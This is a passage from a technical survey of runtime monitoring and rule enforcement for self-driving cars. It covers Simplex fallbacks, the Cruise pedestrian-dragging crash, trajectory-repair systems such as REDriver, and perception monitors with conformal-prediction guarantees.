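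One remedy is to check the fallbacks too. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) describes a driving planner that chooses among manoeuvres such as following the lane or changing to the left. Each manoeuvre must come with a fail-safe trajectory, as in online verification. If a manoeuvre fails this check, the planner tries the next best one, then the rest of its previous plan, then the stored fail-safe trajectory. In a simulated test, the planner without checks changed lanes in front of a fast vehicle and collided with it 3.4 seconds later. With the checks, it stayed in its lane until the vehicle had passed.

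The last resort is an emergency stop, which skips the check because the car needs some command even when every other option has failed. Spieker and colleagues therefore require it to be simple and deterministic, and to work without knowledge of the surroundings. It can still cause harm, for example when another car is following too closely, but a wrong interpretation of the scene cannot make it fail.

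A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can happen when a fallback does depend on understanding the scene. According to an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car in the next lane. That car, operated by General Motors' robotaxi company Cruise, then hit her as well.

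After the car stopped, it tried to pull over to the side of the road. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, its detection system did not register that the woman was underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before it came to a final stop. Fortune (2024) reported that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and that the woman suffered severe injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

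Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact because it gets the car out of traffic, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it. The investigation documents do not describe Cruise's software as a Simplex system, but any backup is likewise safe only in some situations, and the system must identify the situation correctly. Even a proof that the pull-over avoids every person the car detects would not have protected this pedestrian, because the car's assessment of its own situation was wrong. *SOTER* explicitly assumes that the components estimating the robot's state are accurate within known bounds.

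Staying still would have been the better choice for the Cruise car in San Francisco, but a car that stops on a railway crossing needs to move. A car with several fallbacks therefore needs a rule for choosing among them, including when information is missing. After a collision, the rule could require the car to stay still until it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath, with exceptions for places such as railway crossings. The Cruise car instead moved because it had not detected anyone there.

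Regulators also learned about the manoeuvre later than they should have. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to the Quinn Emanuel report. The company tried to show regulators the full video that day but did not mention the dragging. In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The state suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to the federal investigation and accepted a deferred prosecution agreement.

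### Production systems

Some commercial systems also combine a main planner with an independent check or a second driving system. Waymo checks planned trajectories on board the car. Nvidia, which supplies computers and software to car makers, pairs a learned driving system with a conventional one. Both arrangements resemble Simplex, but the arrangement alone does not show what the companies could guarantee. For that, an outsider would need to know:

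- the exact condition that rejects a plan or transfers control
- the longest possible delay before the replacement command reaches the brakes
- what the backup assumes about other road users and the grip of the road
- whether the backup has its own perception

If two driving systems share the same list of detected objects, a pedestrian missing from that list is missing for both.

Open-source systems are easier to judge because anyone can read their code. Apollo's Guardian is structured like a Simplex system, but it switches only when hardware or software fails, not when a plan is dangerous.

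## Repairing the planned trajectory

A Simplex switch discards the main controller's whole plan, even if only one part breaks a rule. Its backup usually slows the car down, which doesn't help when the car is hesitating at a green light. REDriver keeps using Apollo's planner but changes part of its trajectory before the control module receives it. Sun and colleagues designed it to enforce national traffic laws as well as collision avoidance.

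### From a low score to a changed waypoint

For each plan that Apollo issues, REDriver goes through six steps:

1. It builds a trace from the planned trajectory and the predicted surroundings.
2. It calculates the robustness of the specification on that trace.
3. If the robustness is at or below a chosen threshold, it finds the earliest time step at which this happens.
4. It calculates how strongly each variable at that step affects the robustness.
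5. It changes the most influential variable that the car can control, and passes the plan on.
6. It checks the commands that the control module then generates, such as those for lights and signals.

A threshold above zero makes REDriver act before the plan breaks the rule, which leaves some room for errors in the forecast.

In the red-light example from the first section, the robustness of the plan up to zero, two, four and six seconds is 42, 28.66, 17.17 and 6.15. With a threshold of 10, REDriver therefore picks the waypoint at six seconds.

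The fourth step needs a derivative, meaning the rate at which the robustness changes when one variable changes slightly. Robustness consists of nested minimums and maximums, which are hard to differentiate because they jump from depending on one value to depending on another. Sun and colleagues replace them with smooth versions:

```
smooth max(x₁, …, xₘ) = (1/a) · ln( e^(a·x₁) + … + e^(a·xₘ) )
smooth min(x₁, …, xₘ) = − smooth max(−x₁, …, −xₘ)
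```

With a set to 10, the result stays close to the true maximum or minimum. The derivative gives each value a weight. Suppose the rule is "always speed > 5" and the planned speeds exceed 5 by 2.01, 1.13, 0.44 and 0.09. The last value gets a weight of 0.97, so changing the speed at that moment is almost the only way to improve the score.

For the red-light formula at six seconds, the derivative is 0.5 for the distance to the stop line and 0.5 for the distance to the junction. It is practically zero for everything else, including speed. REDriver calculates the size of the change from the gap to the threshold:

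```
change = (threshold − robustness) / derivative
       = (10 − 6.15) / 0.5
       = 7.7 metres
```

The repair moves the six-second waypoint back from 35.85 to 28.15 metres along the road and leaves the other waypoints unchanged. The robustness up to six seconds rises from 6.15 to 13.85.

The repair overshoots its target of 10 because the stop line and the junction are at the same place in this example, but REDriver treats the distances to them as separate variables. Moving the waypoint back by one metre increases both distances, so the robustness rises by a full metre and a shift of 3.85 metres would have been enough. If a change is so large that it lowers the robustness, REDriver halves it until the robustness rises.

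In the sixth step, REDriver edits the control commands to switch on the fog lights and hazard lights. The Chinese rule requires both in fog, which the example includes, and Apollo leaves them off by default. The car has full control over its lights, so this edit ensures compliance with the lighting requirement if the lights work.

### Higher robustness without compliance

Sun and colleagues prove that if the derivative of the smooth robustness with respect to a variable is positive, some small enough increase in that variable raises the smooth robustness. They conclude that every repair raises it, because REDriver halves any change that is too large. The size of the change matters even for simple rules. For example, if the speed must stay between 10 and 100, a car at 8 has a robustness of −2, and raising its speed to 103 would lower the robustness to −3.

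A repair can raise the robustness of part of a plan and still leave the whole plan in violation. In the example, the increase to 13.85 applies only to the first six seconds. The eight-second waypoint is still 0.75 metres past the line while the light is red, so the robustness of the complete plan remains 0, which Sun and colleagues count as a violation.

The repaired plan is also one that an ordinary car could not follow:

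| Time (s) | Original position (m) | Repaired position (m) | Planned speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.83 | 24.83 | 5.44 |
| 6 | 35.85 | 28.15 | 5.09 |
| 8 | 44.75 | 44.75 | 3.89 |

Between four and six seconds the car would have to average 1.7 m/s, and between six and eight seconds 8.3 m/s. But the planned speeds at the three waypoints are all between 3.9 and 5.4 m/s. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore such links between variables. Accounting for them would require a full physical model, which they consider close to rebuilding the planner.

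The method relies on Apollo to replace the plan about ten times a second, so moving a waypoint six seconds ahead may barely affect the car at first. The effect should grow as REDriver repairs each later plan, with the waypoint closer each time. A series of repairs may well stop the car in time, but the proofs cover only a single repair.

The threshold of 10 is also unrealistic. Close to the line at a green light, the red-light formula has a robustness of 1, which is the difference between the codes for green and red. A threshold of 10 would make REDriver change lawful plans to drive through on green. With the thresholds used in the experiments, which were 1.2 or less, REDriver would skip the six-second waypoint in the example and pick the one at eight seconds, when the light is already red. Small changes in position or speed there leave the robustness at 0, so the derivative is almost zero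 and dividing by it gives no sensible distance. The full traffic-light specification has more clauses, which may help, but this formula alone gives REDriver little guidance once the violation is close.

Smoothing also introduces error. With the parameter a set to 10, the smooth minimum of 100 equal values is 0.46 below the true minimum. That is large relative to a threshold of 1.2 or less, although increasing a would reduce the error.

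### Pass rates on Apollo

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in a simulator, on scenarios in which Apollo was known to break Chinese traffic law. They ran each setting 100 times. The main test used the whole of Article 38, which covers green, yellow and red lights, at three junctions. The table gives the number of runs that satisfied the specification on Apollo 7.0:

| Junction | Apollo alone | Apollo with REDriver, best threshold |
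|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 99 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 96 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 |

The best threshold was 0.9 at the first two junctions and 0.6 at the third, a T-junction, where 0.9 gave only 42 lawful runs.

At the first two junctions, Apollo failed because it was too cautious at green lights and sometimes stopped when it had room to pass. REDriver got it moving, and the average trip through the double-lined junction fell from 71 seconds to about 45. The largest gains therefore came from getting an overly cautious car to move, so they are weaker evidence that REDriver can stop a car about to run a red light.

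Apollo sometimes issued a stop command in the heavy traffic at the T-junction. This command takes priority over the planned trajectory, so REDriver's changes had no effect while it was active. An improvement of ten runs in 100 could also be due to chance. The priority is sensible, since a repair that pushes the car forward should not override an emergency stop, but it means that REDriver cannot enforce any rule that requires the car to move during a stop command.

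A wider test covered 14 clauses of the traffic regulations, and REDriver "enforced" seven of them. Sun and colleagues call a clause "enforced" when its average pass rate is above 50%, so the car may still break it in almost half of its runs. This is far weaker than soundness. At the best thresholds, the pass rate rose by 30 percentage points for lane changes, 44 for speed limits and about 56 for traffic lights.

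The seven other clauses failed because the simulator did not support them. For example, REDriver sent the fog light command, but the simulated car had no fog lights and ignored it. The experiments therefore do not show how well REDriver would enforce these clauses on a real car.

### Changing the planner's settings

An enforcer can change the settings that the planner uses to compute the trajectory, rather than editing the trajectory itself. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) present *μDrive*, a language for doing this in Apollo. They designed it mainly to let passengers state their preferences, but tested it on traffic law.

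A μDrive rule has a trigger, optional conditions, one or more actions and an optional event that ends it. For example, one rule limits the car to 15 km/h from 100 metres before a junction until it enters the junction. The planner uses the new setting in its next cycle, so it can produce a trajectory whose positions and speeds are consistent with each other.

In ten scenarios, Apollo complied with the law in at most 40% of runs on its own and in every run with μDrive. But the researchers also gave the car live commands for situations that Apollo could not detect, such as a traffic jam in the junction. The result therefore shows that Apollo can drive lawfully when someone gives it the right instructions, but not that the rules alone would be enough.

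μDrive itself does not check whether the car obeys the law. It also resolves conflicts in a way that suits preferences better than safety rules. If a rule that sets the maximum speed to 40 km/h is active, a second rule that sets it to 30 does not take effect. An enforcer should apply the lower limit, whichever rule came first. Some actions even allow the car to ignore traffic signs.

The tests also exposed a gap in the formal traffic law. In two of the ten scenarios, Apollo failed to give way and crashed, yet both drives had positive robustness under the specification. The software that evaluates the rules, which comes from LawBreaker, did not support complex right-of-way checks, so an enforcer using the same checks would have counted both drives as lawful. Wang and colleagues found the violations by inspecting the drives.

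Someone still has to write the μDrive rules. *FixDrive* describes a system that writes them after a violation, using GPT-4 Turbo, a model that is now old:

1. It finds two moments in the recording of the drive, the violation and an earlier near miss, when the robustness first fell below a threshold.
2. It gives the model a picture of each moment, the rule in words and Apollo's current settings.
3. The model writes μDrive rules in a fixed format, so that the output is always valid code.
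4. The researchers replay the scenario in a simulator to find out whether the new rules prevent the violation.

One suggestion cost about 8 US cents and took less than 15 minutes, most of it spent processing the recording. With only a text description and no pictures, the model found a working repair less often in seven of the eight test scenes.

The same eight scenes provide a direct comparison with REDriver. Each figure comes from 20 runs or 20 suggestions:

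| What went wrong | Apollo: lawful runs | REDriver: lawful runs | FixDrive: suggestions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash after failing to yield on green | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Crash while turning left at a stop sign | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Entered the junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Entered the junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Stuck behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
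| Too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Entered a jammed junction | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The FixDrive paper reports a 100% pass rate in every scene, but this counts only the suggestions that worked. The test is also easier than REDriver's, because FixDrive starts from a recording of the failure and the researchers then test its rules in the same scene. They also chose the near-miss threshold on these eight scenes, and only one of the seven values they tried worked in all of them.

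The red-light result is better evidence for REDriver than the junction tests, because it shows that REDriver can usually stop a car that would otherwise run the light. But three failures in 20 are far too many for a safety function.

REDriver prevented neither of the two crashes, even though the specification now included a rule against collisions. In the first case, according to the researchers, Apollo had predicted that the other vehicle would not get in its way and had decided not to yield. REDriver uses the same prediction and cannot reverse the decision. One of FixDrive's successful repairs instead increased several of the planner's distances, including those for following and yielding, whenever a vehicle was less than 10 metres ahead.

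Rules written for one incident could cause problems elsewhere, so the researchers also applied all 22 repairs to 269 standard Apollo scenarios. The car completed 253 of them, up from 244, and accidents fell from nine to eight. The researchers attribute the remaining accidents to other road users, who typically hit the stopped car from behind. This suggests the repairs are fairly harmless, at least in Apollo's own simulator.

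FixDrive needs a recorded failure before it can help, so it cannot replace an enforcer on the road. An enforcer can deal with a violation as it develops, and engineers can then use FixDrive on the recording to change the planner so that the enforcer intervenes less often.

### Repairs that a car can drive

*Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) addresses REDriver's main weakness by including a model of the car. Its repair program also runs between planning and control and works with any planner. It keeps the beginning of the plan and replaces the rest.

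One of their examples is a car that has to stop at a stop sign for three seconds before it crosses the line. The repair works as follows:

1. The monitor finds that the plan breaks the rule after 3.0 seconds.
2. A logic solver chooses a part of the formula that would make the whole formula true. Its first choice concerns the past, which no manoeuvre can change. Its second choice is that the line must stay in front of the car.
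3. The program estimates the latest moment at which the car can still achieve this by braking or accelerating as hard as possible. Here it is braking after 2.4 seconds.
4. From that moment, it computes the states that the car can reach while following the rule and avoiding collisions.
5. It looks for a smooth trajectory through these states. The new plan stops the car before the line.

Some of the computed states slightly break the rule, so the program checks the finished trajectory again and returns it only if it complies. If no choice in step 2 leads to a valid trajectory, the car can use a fail-safe trajectory or a plan that breaks the rules as little as possible.

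REDriver has no such final check. It passes on the repaired plan even if it still does not comply, and does not alert other components that the repair has failed. The check by Lin and colleagues still depends on the predicted movements of other vehicles and covers only the length of the plan, four seconds in these tests.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 150 scenarios from recorded German traffic in which a driver broke a rule. It found a repair in 98.5% of cases that combined following distance and speed limits, 98.9% of stop-line cases and 75% of cases that involved giving way. An established method that computes a whole new plan under the same rules succeeded in 97.7%, 69.7% and 33.3% of these cases, respectively. In three sample scenes, repairing the plan took 88 to 193 milliseconds, while computing a new one took 0.7 to 2.4 seconds. They also ran the program on a real car, where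 it enforced the stop-line rule.

A planner can also follow traffic rules from the start. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, engineers can write a rule such as a minimum distance directly into the planner's optimisation problem, and add a penalty for breaking rules that allow exceptions. This avoids repairs but requires access to the planner, so repair is more practical when engineers cannot change the planner.

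Several newer methods deal with the moment when the planner takes over again. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, start from a neural network that drives safely in some states and not in others. In one example, the network steers correctly only near the middle of the lane. Elsewhere it drifts further away, towards a construction zone. The method looks for two sets of states:

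- the states in which the network can drive on safely forever
- the states outside this set from which a corrected steering command can bring the car back into it without a collision

It changes the network's output only in the second set and stops once the car is back in the first. REDriver has no comparable condition, and its repair may leave the car where the planner will make the same mistake again.

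In simulated city traffic, the method reduced safety incidents by 48%. Its guarantee assumes that the car's current state and action fully determine its next state, and that the two sets are correct. In practice, neural networks estimate the sets. The remaining incidents could come from errors in these estimates or from situations that no correction could have made safe.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that keeps following a repaired trajectory after checking it, so that a manoeuvre with several stages does not restart at each control step. The planner regains control only when one of its proposals passes the check. If no trajectory passes, the car brakes, but the system does not apply the same check to the braking.

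Some plans need cooperation from another driver. For example, a car merging into dense traffic may find no lawful gap unless someone slows down a little. *CARVE* (Wang, 2026) proposes certificates that state how much the car may ask of each driver. Drivers with priority need not give up anything, while a driver who has to yield may lose up to 80% of the speed they could shed in five seconds. This can be a large reduction. A driver at 10 m/s who can brake at 3 m/s² may have to slow to 2 m/s.

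In 589 replays of recorded conflicts, repairing only the car's own manoeuvre was enough in 36% of cases. Allowing requests to other drivers as well raised this to 99%. The certificate shows only that a request is reasonable under the declared rules. The other driver may not comply, so the car needs a fallback, which Wang includes in the certificate only where one exists.

Repair methods also depend on the driving system around them. *ADReFT* (2025), which trains a model to repair driving decisions, notes that earlier rule-based methods are not directly compatible with its simulator and the two driving systems it tests, one of which is end-to-end. REDriver needs a planned trajectory, predictions and named signals such as the colour of the traffic light, so engineers may have to build interfaces that supply these before they can use it.

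### Compared with braking alone

Braking is enough to enforce a following distance, a speed limit or a stop at a red light, but it cannot switch on the fog lights, move a car out of the fast lane or get it through a green light. REDriver can attempt all of these with one algorithm and needs only a new formula for each rule.

REDriver guarantees much less about each rule than the enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*. That enforcer handles a single distance rule, but its output is meant to satisfy the rule at every moment, under the stated model of both cars. REDriver's proof guarantees only a higher score. This difference matters in the two crash scenes, where REDriver prevented no crashes. A verifier like Pek and Althoff's considers all lawful movements of the other vehicle, so it would not have relied on Apollo's prediction that the vehicle would stay out of the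 way.

Engineers can use both, but the collision check should come last, because a repair can itself create a danger. REDriver's algorithm for moving a waypoint keeps it on the road, but accounts for other vehicles only if the specification includes a rule about them. If the verifier rejects the repaired plan, the car may break a traffic rule, but the collision guarantee still holds. A verifier with a realistic model of the car would probably reject the plan from the red-light example, since no ordinary car could follow it. For this combination to work well, REDriver's repairs would have to stay within the car's physical limits, as those of Lin and colleagues do.

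## Errors in perception and prediction

REDriver assumes that perception data is accurate, and most of the other mechanisms do the same, at least within a known margin. If the errors are larger than assumed, a correct program can return a wrong verdict. A collision check that runs after REDriver can reject a dangerous repair, but it uses the same list of detected objects, so an error in that list can affect both.

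### Missed and phantom objects

Suppose a rule requires a car to stay more than 2 metres from every pedestrian. The car is travelling at 14 m/s towards a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, but the detector misses her. The monitor receives a list of objects with no pedestrians on it, so the rule is trivially satisfied. The robustness stays at whatever high value the program uses for an empty road, even at the moment of collision, and the log records no violation. An enforcer would let the planner's commands through and still count as sound, because soundness covers only the trace that the enforcer receives.

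Perception can also make the opposite error and detect a phantom, an object that is not there. An enforcer brakes for it as designed, and the driver behind has to react to a car that slows for no visible reason.

Errors in perception and errors in prediction both cause crashes. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of automated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights and corrupted the perception output in about half of them. Missed objects, phantom objects, blind regions, delayed data and errors in the angle to other vehicles all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in position brought vehicles closer together but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision.

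Safety monitors have traditionally assumed that perception is correct (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*). This was reasonable for simpler machines. A monitor on a factory robot can compare the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, without a neural network. The same check would make a car stop for everything near it, because the laser does not distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle moving with the traffic. Cars need learned perception because, so far, nothing else makes that distinction well.

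### Comparing sensors and successive frames

A monitor can look for contradictions in sensor data without knowing the true scene. If the camera shows a clear road and the radar detects a vehicle 40 metres ahead, at least one of them is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the disagreement alone does not identify which one. It suggests predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own movement, then trusting the sensor that fits the prediction better. This works only if the earlier frames were right. It can also favour the wrong sensor when a vehicle has just appeared from a side street, because the prediction will not include that vehicle.

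*AD²* (2026) applies the idea to networks that drive directly from camera images. A trained classifier takes two successive images from each of three cameras with overlapping views and checks them for the inconsistencies that deliberate tampering tends to leave. For example, an attack on one camera may change how an object appears in its images while the neighbouring camera still shows the object correctly.

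Consistency checks cannot find errors that all the sensors share. If a parked van hides a pedestrian, the camera, radar and laser scanner all show an empty road, and so does every earlier frame.

### Other vehicles and roadside sensors

A car on the other side of the van may have a clear view of the pedestrian. Castelino and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a monitor that uses such additional views. Connected cars and roadside sensors broadcast the objects they detect, and some road users broadcast their own position from a phone. The monitor combines these messages into one shared picture of the scene and compares each car's object list with it. An object missing from one list is probably a missed detection, and an object on only one list may be a phantom. In either case, the monitor can hand control to a fallback.

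Castelino and colleagues have proposed a simulation to test the concept but report no detection or false-alarm rates. They describe several unsolved problems. Messages arrive at different times, and a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s moves 1.5 metres in 0.3 seconds, so the monitor may treat one cyclist as two and report both a missed object and a phantom. Discarding late messages avoids this but may lose the only report of the pedestrian. Running the monitor on a roadside computer keeps it independent of the car, but makes it slower and leaves it with fewer of the car's signals. The monitor also depends on each sender reporting its certainty honestly and accurately.

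The greatest practical limit is that there may be no other connected vehicle nearby, for example on an empty road at night, so the car needs checks that work without one.

### A second detector with a proven range

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* that fatal collisions of automated cars have often begun with a failure to detect that an obstacle existed. They analysed an older, non-neural method that groups laser measurements into obstacles, and derived strict bounds on what it can detect. *Perception Simplex* (2022) uses such a detector in a safety layer behind a neural perception system. If the detector finds a dangerous obstacle that the neural system has missed, the safety layer takes over and stops the car.

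*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives the form of the guarantee. The detector is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

```
y ≥ k·x + b
```

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The condition also limits how fast the car may safely drive. Take k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres as made-up values, with brakes that deliver 6 m/s² after half a second:

| Obstacle | Height | Certain detection up to | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
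|---|---|---|---|
| Standing child | 1.0 m | 40 m | 19 m/s (69 km/h) |
| Person lying on the road | 0.3 m | 5 m | 5 m/s (19 km/h) |

Engineers must therefore decide which obstacles the guarantee should cover. With these values, a car guaranteed to stop for a person lying on the road could not drive at normal city speeds. The detector will often find low obstacles from much further away than 5 metres, but this is not guaranteed.

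The check covers only whether an obstacle exists. It cannot recognise a red light or a police officer's signal, and its only response is a full stop, which can make the car overly cautious. Its bounds also assume that the laser scanner works as it did in the analysis.

### Monitoring the neural network

Engineers can also monitor the neural detector for signs that it is unreliable. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, sort these monitors by what they read:

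| What the monitor reads | Typical warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The network's input | An image unlike the training data | Misses subtle changes, such as rare environmental conditions |
| Its internal activations | Unusual patterns inside the network | Often needs a lot of computing power |
| Its output | Low confidence, or results that contradict each other | Networks can be confident and wrong |

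Ferreira and colleagues argue that engineers should judge monitors by how well they detect a network's wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar images, because a network may handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

Missed objects are especially hard to find from a detector's output because they have no confidence score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests monitors for such misses on a widely used laser-based detector, using recorded drives. The best monitor reads two early layers of the detector, reduces each channel to five statistics, such as its mean and maximum, and passes the statistics from four successive frames to a small second network. That network estimates the probability that the detector is missing a road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. The detector missed a road user in this corridor in 15% of the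 6,019 test frames.

The monitor can catch more misses if engineers lower its alarm threshold, but it then raises more false alarms:

| Frames with a miss that trigger an alarm | Frames without a miss that also trigger one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

A monitor that used only the detector's confidence did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that misses tend to happen in crowded scenes, which usually also contain some objects the detector recognises with high confidence.

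These rates are far too poor for an enforcer that brakes at every alarm, and the alarm does not give the missed object's position. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal that needs little computation. The car could reasonably respond to it by slowing down a little or leaving a larger gap.

### Turning past errors into a bound

Forecasts can also be wrong, even when perception is right. A verifier can avoid relying on a forecast by allowing for every lawful movement by other road users, but this makes the car drive more cautiously. Conformal prediction, a statistical alternative, uses forecast errors measured on recorded drives to set a safety margin.

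Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to rules in signal temporal logic. The engineer chooses a permitted failure rate δ and collects K *calibration* drives, which must not have been used to train the forecasting program. The method then has four steps:

1. For each calibration drive, forecast the rest of the drive from its first part and calculate the predicted robustness.
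2. Subtract the actual robustness. A positive result means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest, and let C be the error at position ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. On a new drive, certify that the car will obey the rule if the predicted robustness is above C.

For example, a monitor might check the rule "the gap stays above 10 metres for the next three seconds" using 19 calibration drives and δ = 0.1. Since 20 × 0.9 = 18, C is the 18th smallest error, which is the second largest of the 19. If the five largest errors are 1.4, 1.8, 2.3, 3.1 and 5.0 metres, C is 3.1 metres. If the program predicts that the gap on a new drive will shrink to 14 metres, the predicted robustness is 4 metres. This exceeds C, so the monitor certifies the drive with 0.9 metres to spare. If the predicted gap is 12 metres, the robustness is only 2 metres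 and the monitor cannot certify the drive.

If the new drive comes from the same conditions as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance (18 in 20) of being no larger than the 18th-smallest calibration error. This holds for any forecasting program, including a neural network that nobody understands, but a bad program produces a large C.

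A lower failure rate requires more calibration drives. With δ = 0.05, the 19 drives are just enough, and C rises to 5.0 metres. A δ of 0.01 requires at least 99 drives, and one failure in a million requires at least 999,999. Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car steering through a long bend. They used 200 calibration drives and δ = 0.05, so C was the 191st smallest of the 200 errors.

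Another version bounds the error at each future time step separately, which helps identify the part of the rule at risk. Because it divides δ by the number of steps, it needs at least 3,999 calibration drives for a 200-step forecast with δ = 0.05.

### What "with probability 1 − δ" covers

The probability is an average over all drives and all sets of calibration data that the engineers might have collected. It does not apply to each situation separately, so a monitor with a 90% guarantee may be right 99% of the time on the motorway and 60% of the time at busy junctions.

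The guarantee also does not limit the share of certificates that are wrong. In the example, the error exceeds C on at most 10% of all drives. If the monitor certifies only one drive in five, half of its certificates could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can be accurate on average and still miss many dangerous moments. Its monitor estimates robustness from small bird's-eye drawings of traffic recorded by Waymo, with a target of 90%. For one safety rule, it certified 85% of the moments as safe, and 98.5% of these certificates were correct. Yet it also certified 32% of the moments that were actually unsafe. About 96% of all moments were safe, so even a high error rate on the few dangerous ones barely affected the average. Because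 the monitor was tested on drawings, the results do not reflect the difficulties of real camera images.

The guarantee in this test applied to one randomly chosen moment per scenario. Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated the monitor on the worst error in each scenario, which makes the guarantee cover all moments of a scenario at once. The false certificates disappeared, but the share of moments the monitor certified fell from 85% to 52%. An enforcer needs this stronger guarantee because it acts many times a minute.

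### When the road differs from the calibration data

The ranking argument fails if the new drive comes from different conditions than the earlier drives. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this if the engineers know an upper limit ε on the difference. If they measure the difference by *total variation distance*, the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the two sets of conditions, the position in the ranking becomes ⌈(K+1)(1−δ+ε)⌉.

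In the example with 19 drives and δ = 0.1, a difference of ε = 0.05 moves the position from 18 to 19. C rises from 3.1 to 5.0 metres, and the monitor can no longer certify the drive with the predicted gap of 14 metres. Once ε reaches δ, there is no finite bound, however many drives the engineers have recorded. If motorcyclists ride between the lanes on one drive in ten but on none of the calibration drives, ε is at least 0.1, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

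Total variation can also be large when the task has barely changed. In one experiment, a robot arm had to move a box, and the researchers shifted the box's starting area by 1 centimetre in two directions. The total variation between the old and new starting positions alone was almost 0.1. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate how much the forecast errors differ, which is never more than the total variation between the conditions and may be much less. But this requires recordings from the new conditions, and engineers with enough of them could calibrate on them directly. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the same correction to a logic that also describes relations in space, and it also needs a limit on the difference.

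Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used a related method to set the confidence score above which a camera-based detector reports an object, aiming to miss at most 20% of objects. The threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% at night. Recalibrating on night images brought the miss rate back to 20%, but the detector then reported between 43 and 117 phantom objects per image. The detector, YOLOv8x, dates from 2023 and was trained on general photographs, so a newer one trained on driving scenes would probably do better. It would still need recalibrating for different conditions, and the car would have to recognise the conditions it is in. The researchers' attempts to identify fog from camera images failed.

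Their proposed alternative makes the price of safety an explicit choice. The engineer sets λ, the number of false alarms that is acceptable to avoid one miss. If an object is real with probability p, dropping it costs λp on average and keeping it costs 1 − p, so the detector should keep it whenever

```
p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)
```

With λ = 9, it keeps every object with at least a 10% chance of being real. The work is still in progress, and a version with a guarantee for each kind of weather is only planned.

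### End-to-end driving models

The checks on object lists need a list, which an end-to-end model may not publish. Some of these models do not even output a trajectory, only steering and pedal commands. An outside monitor can still use several signals:

| Signal | What a monitor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The car's speed and position, and a map | Speed limits, lane boundaries, distance to the stop line |
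| The planned trajectory, if there is one | Whether the car can physically follow it, and whether it leaves the road |
| Raw sensor data | Obstacles and traffic lights, by means of a separate detector |
| The network's internal activations | Unfamiliar scenes and likely misses, if the developer grants access |

With the first three signals and a good second detector, engineers can rebuild most of the earlier checks, including a fail-safe trajectory. These checks then depend on the second detector instead of the driving model, and that detector can also miss objects. If the model outputs only commands, the monitor loses the several seconds of warning that a trajectory provides.

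*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does not use the object list. It draws the planned trajectory onto the front camera image and asks a vision-language model whether following the plan would cause a collision within 2.5 seconds. It then calibrates the model's judgement with conformal prediction, separately for dangerous and safe cases. This keeps the many safe moments from hiding the misses, which they did in the test on Waymo's data.

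They tested two small models, Qwen and Cosmos, in a simulator. The 15,321 test images included 2,489 in which the plan led to a collision, and the target was to catch 90% of these:

| Monitor | Dangerous plans flagged | Safe plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, uncalibrated | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

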